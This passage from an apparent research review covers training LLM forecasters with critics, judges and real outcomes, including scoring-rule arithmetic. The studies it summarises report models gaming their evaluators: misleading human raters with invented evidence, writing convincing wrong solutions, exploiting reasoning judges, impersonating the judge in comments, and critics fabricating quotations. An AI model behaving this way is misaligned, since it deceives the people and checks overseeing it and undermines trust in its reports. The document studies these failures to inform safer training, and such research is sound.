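The check shows that the answers conflict but not which one to change. Lowering P(A and B) to 0.3, raising P(B given A) to 0.67, or raising P(A) to 0.8 would each remove the conflict. Asking the model to choose among these changes might reveal an unstated assumption, such as that the ceasefire can last only if the treaty talks succeed.

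Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules on models from 2024. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a standard type of automated market. The example scores about 0.011, just above their failure threshold of 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check 41% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% of the time on questions written from news articles.

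The table shows how strongly the size of the violations correlated with Brier scores across models. A correlation of 1 would mean the Brier score rose in exact proportion to inconsistency.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
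| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A forecast equals its expected value after news | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the example was one of the best indicators of accuracy, while the rule about news (the martingale property applied to a single forecast) was among the worst.

These correlations come from only about a dozen combinations of models and instructions, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam. The correlations also compare models with one another, so they don't show that a given model's inconsistent forecasts are its inaccurate ones, which is what a critic would most like to know.

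Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its forecasts to make them consistent. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system enforced, but neither their accuracy, measured by Brier score, nor their consistency on other rules reliably improved. In the ceasefire example, the method would change the three probabilities to about 63%, 56% and 35%, spreading the correction over all three without any evidence about which one was wrong. A forecaster can also satisfy the rules about opposites, rewording and news by always answering 50%.

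However, Paleka and colleagues enforced only those three rules, which were among the weaker guides to accuracy. They did not enforce the rule in the example. Yuan and colleagues' reviser did improve forecasts on clusters of related questions, and it helped more when it could also read the forecaster's reasoning. It may therefore be more useful to re-examine inconsistent forecasts than to correct them by arithmetic.

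## Training models with critics, judges and scored outcomes

Most of the experiments so far gave instructions to models that were already trained. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model with a critic, a judge or the real outcome. The model produces several responses to a question, each response receives a number called the reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. After thousands of questions, the model mostly produces the kind of response that earned high rewards, whether or not the developer wanted it.

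### What each reward encourages

Suppose a model believes that a ceasefire has a chance p of holding and states a probability q. If the ceasefire holds, the squared error is (1 − q)², and if it collapses, the error is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its actual estimate. Other rewards don't have this property. The table shows the expected reward for a model whose estimate is 70%. The last column assumes a judge who is swayed by confidence and approves 90% of forecasts that give a 90% chance.

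| Stated probability | Negative Brier score | 1 point for a correct yes-or-no call | Judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.22 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the model is rewarded for correct calls, it gets the same expected reward whichever of these probabilities it gives. Rewarding it for this judge's approval trains it to claim certainty. A judge that never made mistakes would work as well as the outcome, but real judges make mistakes, and training tends to produce forecasts that exploit them.

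The Brier reward favors accurate probabilities only on average. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, then on about seven questions out of ten, a model that says 100% gets a better reward than one that says 70%. It still does worse overall because its errors on the other three are so large.

### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for winning people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to imitate people's ratings, then uses its scores to reward another. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and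 ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests, which resembled those the students tended to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitated ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, imitated preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
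| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased the number of right answers the models gave. The untrained model often made its wrong answers easy to spot, for example by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

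Wen and colleagues also trained the models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often than after training for approval. The arguments about passages became unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which may be a reasonable response to a model that had not been trained to explain itself.

Rewarding only correctness can make a model's explanations harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but people given 45 seconds to check a solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible.

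Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model that checks solutions, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions from examples labelled right or wrong.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong ones.
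3. The new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, go into the training data for the next round's verifier.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions ended up as easy for people to check as the original model's, and they were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

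In another version, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. By then the prover, which could already do the mathematics, had learned to write convincing wrong solutions. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the fall in accuracy in later rounds, but it didn't measurably help people check the work. However, the test with people was a pilot with design flaws.

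Using a better judge in training may only change how models exploit it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled study in which models trained against judges that reason before scoring got high scores even from a separate, stronger judge. The models did this by learning to write adversarial responses, which exploit a judge's weaknesses. These responses also scored well on a public benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

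### Training against an opponent

The argument for debate suggests another remedy, rewarding a second model for exposing the first one's mistakes. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had models practise against themselves on questions about stories, defending the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also selects debate strategies for persuasiveness. In both studies the judge can't see the text, so debate can help just by supplying missing passages.

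In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and both could see the whole problem. In the version without a critic, the trained model's reward was the share of eight judgments that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the share of judgments that rejected the answer. Neither version based rewards on the correct answers.

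Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy differed less, at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on correct answers.

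The critic helped only if it was trained too. In preliminary tests, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, even though Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics could help a judge assess finished answers. A solver in training can presumably learn to get past a critic that never changes.

While the solver improved, the critic's behaviour got worse. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely confirmed one. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit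 the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A critic can therefore be useful for training even if readers can't rely on it. Rewarding a critic for honesty was also difficult. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic as a judge, it learned to classify solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the original judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because that judge rarely changed its verdicts or was inconsistent.

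Using this design for forecasting would also give the critic an incentive to attack a well-calibrated 70% forecast as hard as an overconfident 99% one, because it would receive a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a forecast.

### Training on resolved questions

Unlike most tasks that need a judge, forecasts can eventually be scored against real outcomes, which no argument can influence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and, in later runs, 100,000 more that software had generated. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeats would have let it memorise outcomes. The table gives results on 1,265 later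 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Best-calibrated trained model | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Seven runs of another trained model, combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both calibration and accuracy, though the market still did far better. The best-calibrated model's Brier score improved by 0.023. If its calibration gap was similar in every bin, Murphy's miscalibration term fell from about 0.008 to 0.003. That drop would account for less than a quarter of the improvement, and better discrimination would account for the rest.

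A detail of the training method nearly spoiled the result. The common method GRPO compares several forecasts for the same question by subtracting their average reward from each and then dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries two forecasts, 90% and 100%:

| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
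| Reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 100%, after subtracting the average | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| 100%, after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The division makes a tiny gain count as much as a large loss. The forecast of 100% scores better nine times out of ten, so training favours it even though its expected Brier score is worse. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division.

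The overconfident model could express doubt in a rationale and then ignore it, as in one that ended, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." A critic might have caught this contradiction, but changing one line of the training formula reduced the overconfidence without one. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that extreme forecasts are a general risk of training on outcomes, and that they probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. The difference between 39.3% and 7.9% suggests that much of this model's overconfidence came from the division in the formula.

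Later systems train on questions whose answers don't exist yet, so leaked answers can't inflate the reward. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searches for evidence on open questions, makes forecasts, and receives the negative Brier score as its reward once the questions resolve. Forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight days of training.

### Adding correctness to the Brier score

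The Brier reward has a loophole when the model chooses its own answer, as with "Who will win the election?" If the model names a candidate with a chance c of winning and honestly states c as its confidence, its expected reward is −c × (1 − c). For a 10% guess this is −0.09, but the model can get the maximum reward of 0 by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a Brier term to a reward for correctness. With one point for a right answer, the honest model's expected reward becomes

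c − c × (1 − c) = c²

This always rises with c, so the model should look for the most likely answer and then state its real confidence. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that the combination improves both accuracy and calibration. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to write reasons that merely fit what happened.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares the rewards on forecasting questions with free-form answers. Training on the Brier score alone made a small Qwen model more accurate, but adding correctness to the reward improved accuracy further without worsening the Brier score. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and otherwise guessed with low confidence on hard questions. The researchers kept the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions,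 where the model can't avoid the question by choosing an easy answer.

### Scientific evidence, with and without written reasons

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, compares training to prompting and recalibration. Each question states a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, and gives up to 16 results from related experiments. The model estimates the chance that a direct test supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are true.

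Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, mainly because their probabilities were too low. They could discriminate somewhat, giving a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but worsened their discrimination. Platt scaling, which never changes discrimination, brought calibration close to that of the trained models.

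Training a Qwen model with proper scores improved both its calibration and its ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, gave a number directly without writing reasons, and ranked the hypotheses correctly 82% of the time. The two best-calibrated versions stated their probabilities in words, one after reasoning and one immediately. Reasoning first improved Qwen's results before training but made them very slightly worse afterwards. The model could therefore be well calibrated on this task without justifying its answers to itself or to a critic.

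The study also measured whether models changed their forecasts by the right amount as each result arrived. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a smaller slope means they were too large. The slope was 0.13 for the original Qwen model answering immediately, so its changes were about eight times too large. After training, the slope was 0.89. The model with the best Brier score had a slope of only 0.41. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still change its forecasts too much in response to new evidence, which matters if a critic is going to supply that evidence.

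When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Since half of the hypotheses were true in every area, the model may just have learned to centre its forecasts on 50%, which would be poorly calibrated for questions where 20% of events happen.

### Paying for the reader's forecast

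Training can also reward an explanation for its effect on a reader's probabilities. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people make calibrated forecasts after reading its text. They used trivia questions to train Llama 2 7B, a small model, towards this goal.

The model first had to learn to express doubt. It wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model summarised them into one, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would express 90% confidence in the first and 5% in the second. The smaller model then learned to write such summaries directly.

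The reinforcement learning stage repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question that the reader will have to answer.
2. A simulated reader receives the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, less a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1.

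Suppose the model thinks that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A paragraph that states the first as fact might lead the reader to give them 99% and 1%. The expected reward is then 0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01 = −1.85. A paragraph that explains both possibilities and leads the reader to 60% and 40% has an expected reward of −0.67. This scheme penalizes convincing a reader of something false more than any other mistake, whereas training for approval can reward it.

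Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained only to include the right answer in its text. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model's text were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This was true for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science questions unlike those in training. The model's calibration error, measured through its readers' forecasts, was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4's text was far more accurate. The readers' probabilities also covered a wide range, so their calibration didn't come from repeating one average figure.

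The readers were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text, so the experiment doesn't show how the explanations would affect someone who has their own opinions or evidence, or who objects. An invented argument also gets the same reward as one that gives the model's real reasons, if both lead readers to the right probability.

Evan Hubinger proposed a related design with an adversary in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of a discussion, much as traders bet on an outcome. A second model is rewarded for finding arguments that change the first model's prediction. Training therefore teaches the first model to allow for those arguments in advance. Ideally, the adversary can no longer move the prediction in a foreseeable direction, so the prediction satisfies the martingale property.

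That still doesn't make the prediction accurate, because the target is the person's final belief. If a clever falsehood would convince the person, a well-trained model predicts that the person will believe it. On questions that resolve, a developer could use the outcome as the target instead, and the first model would then have to learn how much weight each kind of argument deserves. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar "mind-changing" game for future work, in which a prover argues alternately that a claim is true and that it is false.

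### Training confidence inside a discussion

Zhu and colleagues' theorem requires confidence to track correctness. They trained models to meet that condition during deliberation. Each copy of a model gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 10, read the other copies' answers and confidence, and then revised its response. The reward combined correctness with a log score of the stated confidence, so the model had to learn to state its confidence accurately and to use the other copies' confidence.

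To isolate the effect of the confidence score, the researchers trained other copies for correctness alone. When the starting answers were equally varied, the confidence score raised final accuracy across six benchmarks by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a Qwen model and 0.9 for a Llama model. The main results show that the group benefited from the confidence figures, but they don't include calibration error, so they don't show how well calibrated those figures were.

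Platt scaling, a formula for recalibrating confidence, can do part of this job without training the debaters. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, applied it to each of two different models' confidence before showing that confidence to the other. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B together scored 78.3% without confidence figures and 83.1% with recalibrated ones. But Llama alone scored 82.0%, so most of the gain only made up for what the better model had lost by debating.

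### The same forecaster with and without a critic

Training on outcomes has produced better probabilities than the evidence gives any reason to expect from training for approval. This loosely resembles Chang and colleagues' finding that people forecast better when they answer for their accuracy than when they answer for their reasoning. The parallel is loose because a model in training has thousands of chances to learn what fools its raters, while people who are rated once a month have few. Having so few chances may be why the people in their study who answered for their reasoning wrote explanations that were persuasive but no less sound.

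None of these experiments trained the same forecaster with and without a critic and scored both versions on real outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used real outcomes but did not include a critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with and without a critic, but on mathematics. They used a judge's verdict as the reward and measured the accuracy of the model's answers.

Researchers could test the effect of a critic directly by training two copies of one model, both with the negative Brier score as the reward. One would forecast alone, and the other would read a critic's objection before giving its final probability. The first copy would need the same extra computation and search access as the second. Testing both on new questions, with and without the critic, would show whether training with a critic had improved the forecaster itself or only made it dependent on the critic's help.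 The researchers would also have to recalibrate both sets of forecasts and report discrimination separately.

The critic's reward could be the improvement in the forecaster's Brier score. Suppose a forecaster says 90% when the true chance is 70%. If the critic persuades it to say 70%, the critic's reward is 0.32 if the event doesn't happen and -0.08 if it does, which averages 0.04. Persuading it to say 50% would earn nothing on average. If the forecast were already 70%, moving it in either direction would earn a negative reward on average, so this critic, unlike Kenton and colleagues', would do best by leaving a good forecast alone.
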